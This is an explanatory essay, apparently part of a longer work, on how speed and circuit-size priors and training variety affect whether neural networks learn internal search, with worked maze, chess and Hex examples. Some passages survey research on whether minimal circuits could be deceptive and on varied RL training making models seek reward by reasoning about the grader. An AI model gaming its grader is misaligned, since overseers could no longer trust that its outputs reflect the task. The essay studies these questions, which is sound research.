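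Under Kt, 100,000 steps of search add only 17 bits. The search program's advantage over the table shrinks by 12 bits out of almost 200 million. The arrow program was already 800 bits shorter than the search program, and its advantage grows to 803 bits. Schmidhuber's prior doubles the differences in length but doesn't change the order. A logarithmic charge can change the ranking only when two programs' lengths are within a few dozen bits of each other, which hardly ever happens between a general procedure and a written-out table.

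A charge proportional to time penalizes slow programs much more heavily. *Power from Random Strings* (Allender, Buhrman and colleagues, 2005) introduced a measure of this kind, called KT, which adds the number of steps to the program's length. At one bit per step, the search program's total is still far lower than the table's, because the table is about 200 million bits longer and saves only about 100,000 steps. The table would have the lower total only if each step added more than about 2,000 bits.

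As with a pure simplicity prior, how well the search program does depends on which program it is compared with. The signposts score better than the search program once the charge exceeds just over 4 bits per step. Among all four programs, the arrows score best up to about 44 bits per step, the signposts from there to nearly 3 million, and the table above that. The search program never scores best in this maze, though it could in one with many alternative routes.

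Another approach is to set a hard cap on running time. In the standard definition, which Pass gives, the score is the length of the shortest program that produces the output within T steps. A cap of 50,000 steps excludes the maze search, however short it is, because it would fail on distant targets. A cap of 1,000 also excludes the arrows, and a cap of 50 leaves only the table. Below the cap, running time doesn't affect the score, so a program that takes 49,999 steps has no disadvantage against one that takes 30.

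Caps and proportional charges also depend heavily on the machine. *getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* gives the example of checking whether a string consists of some number of 0s followed by the same number of 1s. For a string of N symbols, a computer with one memory tape needs on the order of N log N steps, while one with two tapes needs on the order of N. For a million symbols, the one-tape computer takes about 20 times as many steps, ignoring constants, which raises a Kt score by about 4 bits and a KT score by about 19 million.

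The same post distinguishes a program's average number of steps from its maximum. If breadth-first search stops as soon as it reaches the target, it may visit half the maze on a typical move and all of it in the worst case. Under Kt, this doubling adds one bit, but a cap that applies to every input depends only on the worst case.

### Chess under each charge

A game is a more demanding test, because the number of positions grows exponentially with how far ahead the program looks. With 35 possible moves in each position, looking six moves ahead means examining 35^6, or about 1.8 billion, positions. Under Kt, the running time for this search adds only about 31 bits if each position takes one step, or 41 bits if each takes a thousand. Looking twelve moves ahead instead of six adds another 31 bits.

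Under Kt, even perfect chess by exhaustive search incurs only a small charge for running time. If a game lasts 80 moves, counting both sides, the full tree has about 35^80 positions, a number with 124 digits. Its base-2 logarithm is about 410. Kt would therefore rank the program that examines the whole tree above any equally good program that is more than 410 bits, or 51 bytes, longer. A logarithmic charge does not require a program to finish in a reasonable time.

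At one bit per step, by contrast, the charge for the six-move search is 1.8 billion bits, or 230 megabytes. Stored judgments about positions could replace the search if they were equally good and took less space. A cap of one billion steps would exclude the six-move search but not a five-move search, which examines about 53 million positions. The cap therefore limits the depth of this kind of search but doesn't rule it out. Breadth-first search in the maze can't be shortened in this way and still reach every target.

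### Counting gates

A circuit is a loop-free network of logic gates. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the longest chain of gates that must run one after another. Each time a program repeats a step, the circuit needs another copy of the gates for that step, so a short program with a long loop can become a very large circuit.

*getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* points out that weights based only on running time do not add up to a finite total, so a prior that uses running time also needs a term for program length. A prior based on circuit size needs no separate term, because describing the connections of a circuit with m gates takes on the order of m log m bits, so the number of gates already limits the length of the description.

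Minimal circuit size, like K, is the same for all the maze programs. It is still useful to estimate the circuits that follow each program's method directly:

| Method, written out as a circuit | Gates, roughly | Depth, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search, 2,000 rounds over 10,000 squares | 50 million | 4,000 |
| Arrows, with a signal passing from the target to the root | 50,000 | 2,000 |
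| Signposts | 500,000 | 30 |
| Full table | 200 million | 28 |

These figures count a switch that selects one of two signals as a single gate. The search program was about ten thousand times shorter than the table, but its circuit is only about four times smaller, because each round of the search needs its own gates. The arrows have the smallest circuit, since one gate per square can pass on the signal and a few more can read out the robot's move. Ranking the circuits by depth reverses the order, with the table and the signposts far shallower than the other two.

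Penalizing a circuit's depth does not penalize its width, however. Suppose a circuit scores a million candidate plans in parallel and then compares them in pairs until one remains. This takes only 20 rounds, so the circuit is slightly deeper than one that scores a single plan, though it is about a million times larger. A preference for shallow circuits therefore discourages step-by-step search, but not search that tries many options at once.

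A preference for small circuits also removes any reasoning that always has the same result. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, makes this point in *Open question*, a post on whether the smallest circuit for a task could contain a subprogram with goals of its own. If such a subprogram reasons at length about whether to predict well and always concludes "yes", a circuit with that answer built in does the same job with fewer gates. The maze's walls never change, so the arrow circuit can have them built into its wiring.

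Allender and colleagues proved that KT and circuit size are each at most a polynomial in the other, so a function with an extremely high value on one measure also has a high value on the other. If the input is short, their construction turns a program that runs for t steps into a circuit with on the order of t³ gates. But when t is 100,000, t³ is a million billion, so the bound is too loose to determine which of two maze programs a preference for small circuits would favour.

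### When does the clock start?

In all these comparisons, the program starts from scratch at each move, but a short program can also work out its signposts or table once and reuse them. In the maze, it can number the squares and write the signposts in one pass through all the squares. Building the full table takes longer, about a billion steps in total, because each of the 10,000 targets needs its own breadth-first search outward to find the right move from every square.

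| Program | Length as written | Preparation steps | Steps per move | Bits stored afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search at every move | 18,400 | None | 100,000 | 18,400 |
| Write signposts, then read them | About 19,000 | 100,000 | 100 | 450,000 |
| Build the full table, then read it | About 19,000 | 1 billion | 30 | 200 million |

If preparation is free and only the program as written counts towards length, the two programs that prepare are nearly as short as the search program and far faster. Any noticeable charge per step then favours them over search. If preparation time also counts, the result depends on how many moves the robot makes. The signposts take about as long to write as one search, so they save time from the second move on. The full table saves time over repeated search only after about 10,000 moves. It takes about 14 million moves to beat the signposts, because it is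 only 70 steps faster per move.

Counting storage changes the result again, because the finished table then adds to the length. The choice between these ways of counting can matter far more than the choice between Kt and KT. Under Kt, a billion steps of preparation add 30 bits, while counting the finished table as length adds 200 million bits.

The formal definitions also differ on whether to count the time needed to produce the whole output or just one entry. Levin's original Kt counts the time a program takes to print a whole string, which for a maze policy would be the full list of 100 million moves. Allender explains that Kt stays essentially the same if the program has to produce only one requested entry at a time, because Kt includes only the logarithm of the running time. In the maze, the charge for time would be 30 bits for the full list and 17 bits for a single move.

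KT has to time single entries, because printing the whole list takes at least 100 million steps and would give every program an enormous score. But timing single entries also means that nothing carries over from one entry to the next. A program that builds the table first would have to rebuild it for every move, at a billion steps each time, so it would score far worse than the search program.

Training can prepare a policy to solve later tasks faster. Achille and Soatto study solvers for tasks whose answers a program can check, such as finding a proof. The charge for time makes learning worthwhile in this setting, because without it a solver could try every possible answer until one passed the check and would not need to learn anything. They prove that the greatest speed-up from past data is a factor of 2^I, where I is the number of bits of information the data contain about the solution.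 Making a search a million times faster therefore requires at least 20 bits of relevant information.

### When a search replaces the program it finds

A mild charge for time can do more than tolerate search. Christiano has argued that it can favour a further level of search, one that looks for a program instead of a move. Suppose we want a program with some property that is simple to state and quick to check. The program we have in mind has 1,000 bits and runs for 2^2000 steps. The prior is milder than Kt, so running four times as long costs as much as one extra bit of length. The program's score is

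1,000 + ½ × 2,000 = 2,000.

Now consider a very short program that tries all programs in order of their Kt scores, checks each one for the property and uses the first that passes. According to the bound that Achille and Soatto cite from Levin and Solomonoff, a search of this kind takes at most about 2^length times as long as the program it is looking for. Here that is 2^1000 × 2^2000 = 2^3000 steps. The score of the search is

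½ × 3,000 = 1,500,

plus a few bits for its own code. It therefore ranks almost 500 bits ahead of the program that it finds. The search also ranks programs by Kt, under which every doubling of time costs a full bit. Someone who chose the milder prior would end up with a program chosen by a rule that puts more weight on speed.

The general case shows where this stops. Let each doubling of time cost a bits, let the program have ℓ bits and let the search with its check have s. The search saves the program's own ℓ bits, but it runs 2^ℓ times as long, which costs aℓ. It scores better when

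ℓ(1 − a) > s.

The program's own running time cancels out. If a is ½, as in Christiano's example, the search outranks the program whenever the program is more than twice as long as the search. If a is 1, as in Kt, a blind search never outranks the program it finds, and 1 is the smallest value of a for which this holds. In the variant by Filan and colleagues, a is also 1. In Schmidhuber's original speed prior, a is ½, because an extra bit of length divides a program's weight by four, as does running four times as long. The argument about Christiano's example therefore applies to that prior too.

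A better search method would outrank the program even under Kt. Christiano supposes that some local search, which improves a candidate piece by piece, can fill in a 1,000-bit program in 2^500 steps. The search then scores about 500, against at least 1,000 for the program itself. With such a method, each doubling of the final program's running time in effect counts as much as two extra bits of its length. How strongly a prior favours speed therefore depends on the best search methods that a program can contain, which can't be determined from the prior's formula alone.

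A steep penalty on running time can have the opposite effect. *getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* treats this as the main obstacle to using speed priors for safety. The fastest way to search for a program may be to try simple ones first, and the search may then settle on a program that is simple but slow. A search in order of Kt, for example, ranks programs almost entirely by length. So a prior that strongly favors speed may select a search that gives speed very little weight when choosing another program.

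Christiano's numbers are deliberately unrealistic. A search of 2^3000 steps could never finish, and a blind search short enough to run would save little code. In T steps it can try at most T programs, so it can replace only about log₂ T bits of code. A billion billion steps would save about 60 bits, less than eight bytes. The argument therefore matters in practice only for search methods far better than blind trial. Gradient descent is one, since it sets millions of parameters without trying every combination. But how well it works depends on the problem, and no general bound like 2^ℓ applies to it.

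The argument also requires the property to be much simpler than the program. Christiano notes that the reverse is usually true in machine learning, where the model is simpler than the data it must fit. In the maze, checking a route requires the map, so the search would still have to store the map's 16,800 bits and could save only the planner's 1,600. Under the milder prior, a program that rediscovers breadth-first search by blind trial would outrank one that contains it, provided that the blind search and its check take less than about 800 bits. The robot would then wait about 2^1617 steps for its first move.

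## When is search worth its running time?

Hubinger and colleagues suggested in 2019 that a speed prior would disfavour search. They thought of search as work delegated to the network. Training can either find good rules in advance and store them, or produce a search routine that the network runs whenever it acts. A penalty on running time counts against the search routine, so more of the work should happen during training. They also conjectured, in what they called a speculative claim, that neither the smallest nor the shallowest circuit for a problem can be a system that searches.

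In the maze, the effect of a time penalty depended on how steeply it rose. But a standard neural network isn't penalized for each step. Its designers fix the amount of computation in a forward pass before training, and the network uses all of it on every input, easy or hard. Running time still matters because computation used to compare options can't be used for anything else.

### A fixed amount of computation

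In *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022), Ivan Vendrov argues against learned search by picturing a network as a machine limited to 50 sequential steps, 100 million multiply-adds per step and 100 kilobytes of memory for intermediate results. Training looks for the parameters that give the best approximate answers within those limits, and a network gains nothing by leaving some of the computation unused. Training therefore favors search only if it gives better answers than anything else the machine could do with the same 5 billion multiply-adds.

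Human programmers' time usually costs more than the computer's, so they write the shortest program that solves the problem exactly. Vendrov thinks this program is usually some form of search with a simple objective. People who expect to find search inside a network may be applying an intuition from writing code, where the pressures are different.

Search is worth its running time if choosing among many plans gains more than the machine loses by using less computation on each. As a rough example, suppose the machine can use 5 billion multiply-adds, either all on one plan or split equally among 100 candidates, with 50 million to produce and score each. If plan quality follows a bell curve and the scores are perfectly accurate, the best of the 100 is on average 2.5 standard deviations better than a typical one. If the scores have a correlation of only 0.5 with true quality, the gain is half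 that. With 10,000 candidates and perfect scores, the gain rises to just 3.9 standard deviations, and each candidate gets only 500,000 multiply-adds.

Vendrov allowed for exceptions. One is a domain with few regularities to exploit, such as a maze that changes at random in every episode. No shortcut is available there, so search wastes little or nothing compared with the alternatives, and even a weak preference for simple programs could decide the matter. (Search is not quite the only option. If the maze has no loops and the network sees all of it, the network can close off every dead end, then every new dead end that this creates, until only the route remains. This method works on any loop-free maze without comparing routes, though it also needs many rounds in sequence.)

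Evolution, the usual example of an optimization process that produced systems that search, is another exception. It selects DNA, which has to specify a brain in far fewer bits than a list of the brain's connections would take, so it favours compact designs. Gradient descent has no such bottleneck because it sets each connection directly. Future training methods might have one, for example if many distant computers had to share updates over slow links.

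One commenter replied that humans could hardly have been so successful without search. Vendrov thought language and imitation mattered more, because they let humans accumulate knowledge and coordinate on a massive scale. Vendrov's example of strong play without much search was AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II. AlphaStar very likely doesn't evaluate many possibilities before it acts, whereas AlphaZero uses tree search to consider tens of thousands of positions per move.

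Vendrov's argument is also only about comparing many candidates. A system can pursue a goal without doing that, as a thermostat does. Gradient descent might well produce more elaborate controllers of this kind, including ones that represent outcomes and steer towards them.

### How general search gets cheaper

John Wentworth replied within days that good general search spends little of its time generating complete plans and throwing most of them away, unlike the procedure whose running time Vendrov was estimating.

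One way to avoid that work is to drop some constraints at first, a method called problem relaxation. Someone planning a trip to the shops needs free time, a shop near the day's other errands, enough petrol and a way to get frozen food home before it melts. They can start by considering only time, which leaves a few gaps in the calendar, then pick one and bring back the other constraints. The same steps work for planning a workout or a holiday, so a network that contains a relaxation routine can generate heuristics for many goals instead of storing them all.

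Search can also call itself on subproblems. To find a route from Los Angeles to Seattle, a program can look for a route from Los Angeles to Sacramento and another from Sacramento to Seattle. The same routine can find both if it accepts any start and destination. In the earlier example, 30 possible actions at each of ten steps gave 600 trillion sequences. If the state after five steps is specified, the program can search each half separately and examine at most 49 million sequences. Even if it has to try 1,000 possible halfway states, it examines about 49 billion, or one twelve-thousandth of the original number.

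These methods greatly reduce search's running time, but unevenly. Relaxation helps least in the random mazes that Vendrov had already conceded. Straight-line distance is a poor guide in a winding maze, where the correct route often starts by leading away from the target. It is a good guide on an ordinary road map, but a stored rule, such as taking the main road towards the right city, also works well there. Wentworth's reply shows that search can be fast enough to be practical in orderly environments, but not that it beats direct rules there.

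Wentworth partly changed Vendrov's mind. Vendrov called general-purpose heuristic generators a strong reason to expect training to select something like A*, despite the overhead, and added Wentworth's points to the post's caveats. Vendrov found the argument from subproblems even stronger, but only for recurrent networks, which feed their results back in and can run the same routine again. A standard transformer has a fixed series of layers, so a routine can't simply call itself within one forward pass. Vendrov still rejected the argument that training favours search because search is compact.

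### One goal or many?

Wentworth's argument requires a routine that accepts many goals. A critic of his earlier proposal to redirect a network's search asked why training would produce such a routine in a network that only ever has one goal. Gradient descent could instead build in heuristics that speed up progress towards that goal but are useless for any other.

The maze of 10,000 squares partly supports this objection. If the robot's target never changes, each square can hold an arrow pointing along the route to the target. The arrows take 20,000 bits, only 1,600 more than the map and breadth-first search together, and the robot reads one arrow per move instead of running a search of 100,000 steps. A penalty of 0.02 bits per step is enough to make the arrows the better program.

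Wentworth answered that even if the outermost search always has the same goal, the searches for subproblems inside it have different targets. If the robot first has to fetch a key that may lie on any square, a single set of arrows can't always lead it to the key. Storing a set for every possible position takes 200 million bits in total, so a search routine that accepts any target again takes fewer bits.

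The critic agreed that a network could have this design, but still expected trained systems to be closely adapted to their training domains, with search in a minor role.

### How much variety does search need?

The toy model in the 2019 paper describes when varied tasks make search worthwhile. As before, training has P bits of optimization for N instances and spends f(x) of them on a search that contributes x bits per run. Hubinger and colleagues suppose that training picks the x that maximises each instance's total,

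(P − f(x))/N + x.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" leaves f unspecified. Suppose, for illustration, that P is 10,000 and f(x) is x², so a search that is twice as powerful takes four times as much optimization power to build. Setting the derivative, 1 − 2x/N, to zero gives x = N/2. But x² can't exceed the 10,000 available in training, so x can't exceed 100.

| Instances (N) | Best x | Bits spent on building the search | Total per instance | Total per instance without search |
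|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 5,000.5 | 5,000 |
| 100 | 50 | 2,500 | 125 | 100 |
| 200 | 100 | 10,000 | 100 | 50 |

With two instances, search adds only half a bit to 5,000. With 100 instances it supplies 40% of the total, and with 200 it supplies all of it, because the whole training budget goes into building the search. The change is gradual because of the choice of f. If every bit of search took a flat 50 bits to build, the best choice would jump from no search at 49 instances to only search at 51.

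The model leaves out running time, though Hubinger and colleagues mention in a footnote that limited computing power must put some maximum on x. A blind search needs to test 2^x candidates to contribute x bits, so the 50 bits in the table would take about a million billion candidates for each decision. If the network can test only a million, x can't exceed 20. With 200 instances, each then receives 68 bits instead of 100. Search is still worth building, but most of the bits come from stored rules. Better search methods raise the maximum, which is why Wentworth's reply matters here too.

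A more serious problem is the assumption that every instance needs a completely distinct policy. One commenter pointed to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, which did well on many tasks with a single policy, predicting the next word. As the number of tasks grew, spending effort on training one policy for all of them became more attractive, which is the opposite of what the theoretical model implies.

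The model's results change drastically if instances share even a little. Suppose a tenth of the bits that training uses for stored rules help in every instance, and training has to divide only the rest. With 200 instances, each gets about 1,045 bits without any search. The best search contributes about 5 bits and raises the total to 1,047. Adding more instances makes almost no difference, since the best x never exceeds 5, however large N is. If only a hundredth of the bits help everywhere, the best x at 200 instances is about 33, and search supplies a fifth of the total. Whether search is worth its running time therefore depends on how much the instances have in common, and we can learn little about that by counting them.

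Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that the count, N, is also vague. One environment might have fixed broad features and random details, while another might have two very different kinds of instance that each vary little. It's unclear which has the larger N.

Another commenter disputed the assumption that building a search is about equally hard in any environment. Efficient search has to use what the model has already learned about the domain in training, or it repeats that work. Some problems that are hard in general become easy with the right structure. For example, finding the longest path through a network of one-way links is quick if the network has no loops. Hubinger and colleagues accepted that the difficulty varies, but expected environments to differ more in how much optimization they need than in how hard it is to build a search for them.

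### Could heuristics be enough?

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued in the same discussion that a large enough bundle of heuristics can reach any level of performance on realistic tasks. Hubinger and colleagues had suggested that a network trained to play chess well would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search. Shah expected that a network with enough capacity and training wouldn't have to, although adding a small hand-written search would probably improve it further. Hubinger believed that AlphaZero's network without its tree search played at about International Master level, which is strong but not superhuman, and suspected that the network already did some optimization internally. He saw the difference as a matter of degree, in that heuristics can do well, some search does better and more search does better still.

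Shah also pointed out that AlphaZero has a perfect simulator, because its designers gave it the rules. A system that has to learn how its world works may predict the consequences of its actions badly, which would make search less useful. The leading systems of the time for StarCraft and Dota, another complex video game, relied mostly on training rather than search.

A commenter then invented a game to show that heuristics can fail. Two players take turns adding an A or a B to a string, and after each turn a computer replaces the string with its SHA-256 hash, a scrambled code designed to have no usable pattern. After ten turns, the first player wins if the string's first bit is 1.

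If the game always starts from an empty string, a table can replace the search, because one player's strategy has to cover only 31 positions. A table wouldn't work for the commenter's one-player version, which starts from a random string, because there are far too many starting strings. A player who ignores the hash wins half the time, but one who can compute it needs to try only about two sequences on average to find a winning one, so a small amount of search makes a win almost certain.

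Shah accepted the example and restricted his claim to "realistic" tasks, a class he did not know how to define. The commenter suggested that machine learning itself might be a realistic task that is hard to do without search.

### Storing answers or learning them on the spot

Later in 2019, Hubinger used the same idea against the conjecture about circuits. *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* considers tasks such as "classify this image according to this training data". To do well, a circuit has to handle new training data, and the way that takes the least computation may be to learn from the data as it runs, which involves a search over possible classifiers.

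A circuit could instead store an answer for every possible task. Hubinger agrees that it will do this when there are few tasks. But each new task enlarges the table, while the same learning routine handles them all. If a stored answer takes 1,000 gates and the learning routine takes 50 million, learning needs fewer gates once there are more than 50,000 tasks. Real learning problems can easily involve more tasks than that, since a hundred pictures, each labelled yes or no, can be labelled in 2^100 ways.

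In the formal part of the argument, Hubinger assumes that for some set of tasks, the smallest circuit with a given average performance first searches for a good policy and then runs it. The proof combines these tasks into one larger task, which begins by presenting one of them at random. The requirement on average performance stays the same, so the same searching circuit is also the smallest for the combined task. The policy it finds needn't be small or fast.

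A commenter noticed that the proof never uses the fact that the circuit searches, and that "deceptive" could be replaced by any other property. The proof carries a property of the circuit over from a set of tasks to a single task. The claim that some smallest circuit searches is a premise, supported by the example of machine learning and the comparison with a stored table.

Shah objected to this premise. People use machine learning because they can't write an image classifier directly, but a program that already contained the right classifier would be faster than one that has to learn it. Selecting for speed removes all unnecessary computation, so it should replace any search with its result. If there are several tasks, the program can work out which one it has been given and run the finished policy for it. In a predictable environment it can store even less, because it needs the right actions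 only along the path it takes.

Hubinger replied that the smallest circuit and the fastest program are different things. A giant table may be quick to consult, but a circuit has to contain the whole table. Hubinger also gave the example of finding the lowest point of an arbitrary convex (bowl-shaped) function. There are infinitely many such functions, and even for a large finite set it seemed hard to do better than gradient descent.

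If the function in this example is quadratic, its lowest point is the solution of a set of linear equations, which Gaussian elimination calculates directly, without search. With 1,000 variables, this takes roughly 670 million arithmetic operations. One step of gradient descent, which searches for the lowest point, takes about 2 million, so gradient descent is faster if it gets close enough within about 300 steps. A few steps are enough if the function is shaped like a round bowl, but a long, narrow bowl may need thousands. Which method is faster therefore depends on the function's shape and the accuracy required.

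In the exchange, Shah withdrew an earlier suggestion that the smallest circuit and the fastest program are roughly the same, and agreed that a table can't cover infinitely many inputs. He still expected the fastest solution to be a combination of very good heuristics. On this view, designers fall back on learning on the spot when they don't know the problem well enough to write the heuristics down.

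Vendrov later described *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* as mostly independent of Hubinger's argument. Hubinger asked what follows if search is the most efficient way to solve some task, and whether anyone can rule out a bad outcome. Vendrov was concerned with what usually happens, and he doubted that search is the most efficient way to solve typical modern tasks.

### Trading training for search in Hex

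In board games, researchers can directly measure how much training it takes to replace a given amount of search. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 AlphaZero networks to play Hex, a game where each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board with tokens. The boards ranged from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9, small enough to compare the networks with a program that plays perfectly.

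During training, each network chose its moves using a 64-node tree search. Jones then took snapshots of networks trained on the largest board and varied the search size from 1 to 512 nodes during play. Larger searches made the same network substantially stronger. With ten times more training compute, a network could play equally well using about one-fifteenth of the compute at play time, until the search was down to a single node.

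At this rate, about 34 times as much training compute would replace the whole 64-node search, provided that each node takes the same amount of compute. Whether the extra training is worthwhile depends on how often people will use the network. Suppose that training takes 10^16 operations and each move with search takes a billion. Training ten times as long adds 9 × 10^16 operations and saves about 930 million per move, so it reduces total compute after roughly 100 million moves. A widely used system might make that many moves in a short time, but a rarely used one would use less compute overall with search than with the extra training.

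Jones had expected a little compute at play time to replace much more training compute, and was surprised that the two traded almost evenly. His explanation resembles the diversity model. A search at play time only has to find a good move in the current position, whereas training has to improve play across every position. This favours search when positions have little in common, but positions in Hex evidently have enough in common for training to use compute about as effectively.

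The measurement is limited evidence about learned search because Jones varied a hand-coded tree search attached to the network and did not examine the network's internal computation. More training might have improved the network's direct judgments, taught it to do some search internally, or both. The network also learned from games played with tree search, so much of its skill comes from search during training, even when it plays without search.

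Later work on language models gives no single exchange rate comparable to Jones's. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) treats the training and sampling budgets separately. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens of text takes about 6ND operations, and drawing k answers from it takes about 2Nk operations per token. The same two budgets would therefore cover either a model of 8 billion parameters trained on 160 billion tokens and sampled once, or a model of 1 billion parameters trained on 1.28 trillion tokens and sampled eight times. If each of the small model's answers has an independent 20% chance of being right, at least one of the eight is right 83% of the time. Counting repeated samples in this way favours smaller models with longer training than the standard rule for a single answer recommends. The smaller network leaves room in the budgets for both longer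 training and more search.

The calculation credits the model with success if any of its answers is right, so in practice the system also needs a way to identify the right one. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) studies a simplified mathematical model in which a reward model scores the candidate answers. When the reward model is good and the task is easy enough, drawing more candidates improves results more than adding training data does, but this advantage shrinks as the task gets harder. This casts some doubt on the idea that search is most valuable on the hardest problems, at least where the system both generates poor candidates and judges them poorly.

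### What varied training selects for

The diversity model assumes that training picks the best amount of search, but real training changes a network a little at a time. Recent work tries to predict which traits spread during this process. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. It is meant to help developers identify and address the pressures that make unwanted traits more common.

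*Physics of RL* uses a toy model to develop the hypothesis that more varied training makes a model more likely to seek reward, which means reasoning about what the grader will reward instead of just acting in ways that happen to earn it. Such reasoning may be very rare at the start of training and still dominate by the end, if training is varied enough. The boundary between where it dominates and where it doesn't is nearly a straight line when initial frequency and training variety are plotted on logarithmic scales. If the reasoning is ten times rarer at the start, the variety must therefore be multiplied by a roughly constant factor for it to dominate.

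The mechanism is probably the same division by N as in the 2019 model. If 100 environments share a fixed number of training updates, a habit that helps in only one of them can benefit from about a hundredth as many updates as a habit that helps in all of them.

A general search routine would also help in many environments, but the hypothesis extends to search only by analogy. A model can seek reward without comparing any plans, by following a rule such as writing whatever passed similar tests before, and a maze planner searches without representing a grader. Varied environments push a network toward methods that carry over between them, but those methods can include direct rules as well as explicit search. The arrow program works for every target in its maze, and GPT-2's single policy worked for many tasks.

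A trait also has to be present before training can select it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tests the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology, on small language models. In its basic form, the equation sets the change in a trait's average level equal to the covariance between the trait and reproductive success, divided by average success. If 10% of a population has a trait and carriers leave 20% more offspring, 11.8% of the next generation has it. In reinforcement learning, reward takes the place of offspring. The equation closely tracked the traits of the models' outputs, and a trait that no output displayed could not become more or less common, however strongly it was associated with reward.

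Search can be hard for gradient descent to find, a problem Hubinger and colleagues called reachability. Gradient descent moves by small improvements, but a search routine may need many of its parts in place before it helps at all. For example, a network that can generate plans but not judge them gains nothing from generating more. Gradient descent can learn useful heuristics one at a time, since each improves performance a little.

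Even a complete planner earns no more reward than stored rules that produce the same actions. Reward can therefore favour the planner only if training includes situations that the rules get wrong, such as when a wall has moved.

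## Does training favour simple functions, and are those short programs?

Ordinary training doesn't measure program length. The loss function compares a network's outputs with the right answers, and the number of parameters stays the same throughout. If training still favours simple solutions, one proposed explanation is that simple functions may occupy more of the space of possible parameter settings.

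Suppose a network has 1,000 weights, each either +1 or −1. One function needs 100 of them to have particular values, and the other 900 make no difference. A random setting computes this function with probability 2^(−100). A function that needs 120 particular values has probability 2^(−120), about a millionth as much. Solomonoff's prior similarly gives a program of n bits a weight of 2^(−n), but in the network only the weights that need particular values count as bits.

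Training starts from random weights. If it reaches each region of weight space that fits the data with a probability roughly proportional to the region's size, it will usually find a function that needs specific values for only a few weights. Researchers call this the volume hypothesis. It requires that simple functions occupy more of weight space and that gradient descent ends up in large regions more often than in small ones.

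### Functions of seven bits

Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis argued in 2018 that a bias of this kind explains why neural networks do well on new data. They found that the probability of a random network computing a given function falls roughly exponentially with the function's complexity. But they had no good way to change the strength of the bias, so some other property of the networks might have explained their performance on new data.

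Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, found a way to vary it. They studied functions that take seven bits and return one. There are 128 possible inputs, so a string of 128 output bits describes each function completely, and there are 2^128 (about 3 × 10^38) such functions. They estimated a function's complexity K by how well its string compresses under a Lempel-Ziv method, which looks for repeated patterns. An alternating string of 0s and 1s has low complexity, while one with no pattern has high complexity.

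They then set the weights of a ten-layer network at random 100 million times and recorded which function it computed. The probability of a function f was at most about

2^(−a·K(f) + b),

where a and b are constants. The spread of the random weights controlled the strength of this bias. A narrow spread makes the network "ordered", and a wide one makes it "chaotic", which means that small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer. The bias towards simple functions is weaker in the chaotic network.

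A modest weakening of the simplicity bias matters a great deal because complex functions are so numerous. Each extra bit of complexity doubles the number of functions. In the ordered network, it also roughly halves each function's probability, so the two effects cancel and a random network is about equally likely to have any level of complexity. If it took two extra bits to halve the probability, functions of 100 bits would together be 2^40 times as likely as functions of 20 bits. Mingard and colleagues estimate that their chaotic network still gives the simplest functions about 10^25 times the average probability, yet it mostly produces complex ones.

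They next trained both networks on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the rest. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit 64 examples perfectly, and a learner that picks one at random gets half of the remaining answers wrong. On simple targets, the ordered network made far fewer errors than the chaotic one. It typically learned a function simpler than the target, while the chaotic network learned a more complex one. Both did badly on very complex targets.

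Mingard and colleagues also discarded every function above a chosen complexity. All the learners did best when this limit equalled the target's complexity. Raising it further made the random learner steadily worse but hardly affected the ordered network, which rarely learned the more complex functions now allowed.

Finally, they tried to predict the results of training from the random networks alone. Their formula for how often training on m examples ends at complexity K is

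predicted frequency ∝ P(K) × (1 − ε)^m.

P(K) is the probability that a random network has complexity K, and ε is the error rate of the most accurate functions at that complexity. The second factor is the chance that a function with this error rate gets all m training examples right. With an error rate of 10% and 64 examples, that chance is about 0.1%.

The formula does not describe gradient descent, yet it reproduced the main trends in 1,000 training runs for each of three targets, with training sets of different sizes and with both ordered and chaotic networks. This is good evidence for the volume hypothesis in small networks, though the formula predicts only the complexity of the learned function, not the function itself. More chaotic networks also generalized worse on MNIST handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, but those networks were too large for the calculation, so the evidence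 there is only a similar pattern.

Fink (2026), in *Deep-layered machines have a built-in Occam's razor*, proved that as an idealized layered machine gets deeper, the distribution of its outputs approaches algorithmic probability, the chance that a random program produces each output. With still more layers, the machine gives only the constant answers "true" and "false".

### Does gradient descent behave like guessing?

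The most direct test of the volume hypothesis replaces gradient descent with random guessing. A program draws random weights until it finds a network that fits the training data, then tests that network on new data. If volume explains generalization, the guessed networks should do about as well as trained ones.

*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) describes two groups that ran tests of this kind and reached opposite conclusions. Peleg and Hein (2024) found that guessed networks generalized worse than trained ones, but they used at most 32 training examples because guessing quickly becomes impractical as the data grow. Yang and colleagues used a method from molecular physics to estimate volumes with much more data. In many cases, most of the volume that fitted the training data belonged to networks that did at least as well on new data as carefully trained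 ones. In one case this effect disappeared once the network was wide enough.

Pakman and colleagues suspected that the amount of data explained the difference. They used image-recognition networks with 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each either +1 or −1, and training sets of 30, 300 and 600 images. Guessing weights at random would never find a good network, so they used a random walk that flips a few weights at a time and avoids pairs of training and test accuracies it has already visited often. This let them estimate how many of the possible weight settings produce each pair.

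Gradient descent beat random sampling when there were few training images, but its advantage generally shrank as the training set grew. So volume doesn't fully explain gradient descent's performance with little data, though it may explain most of it with more data, at least in small networks with weights of this unusual kind.

Real training is also unlikely to sample networks exactly in proportion to their volume. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, think this strong hypothesis is probably false, partly because training would have to run unrealistically long for it to hold. They defend a weaker version, in which the chance of ending up in a given low-loss region is proportional to its volume, but gradient descent may favour some points within the region.

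### Starting from a perfect network

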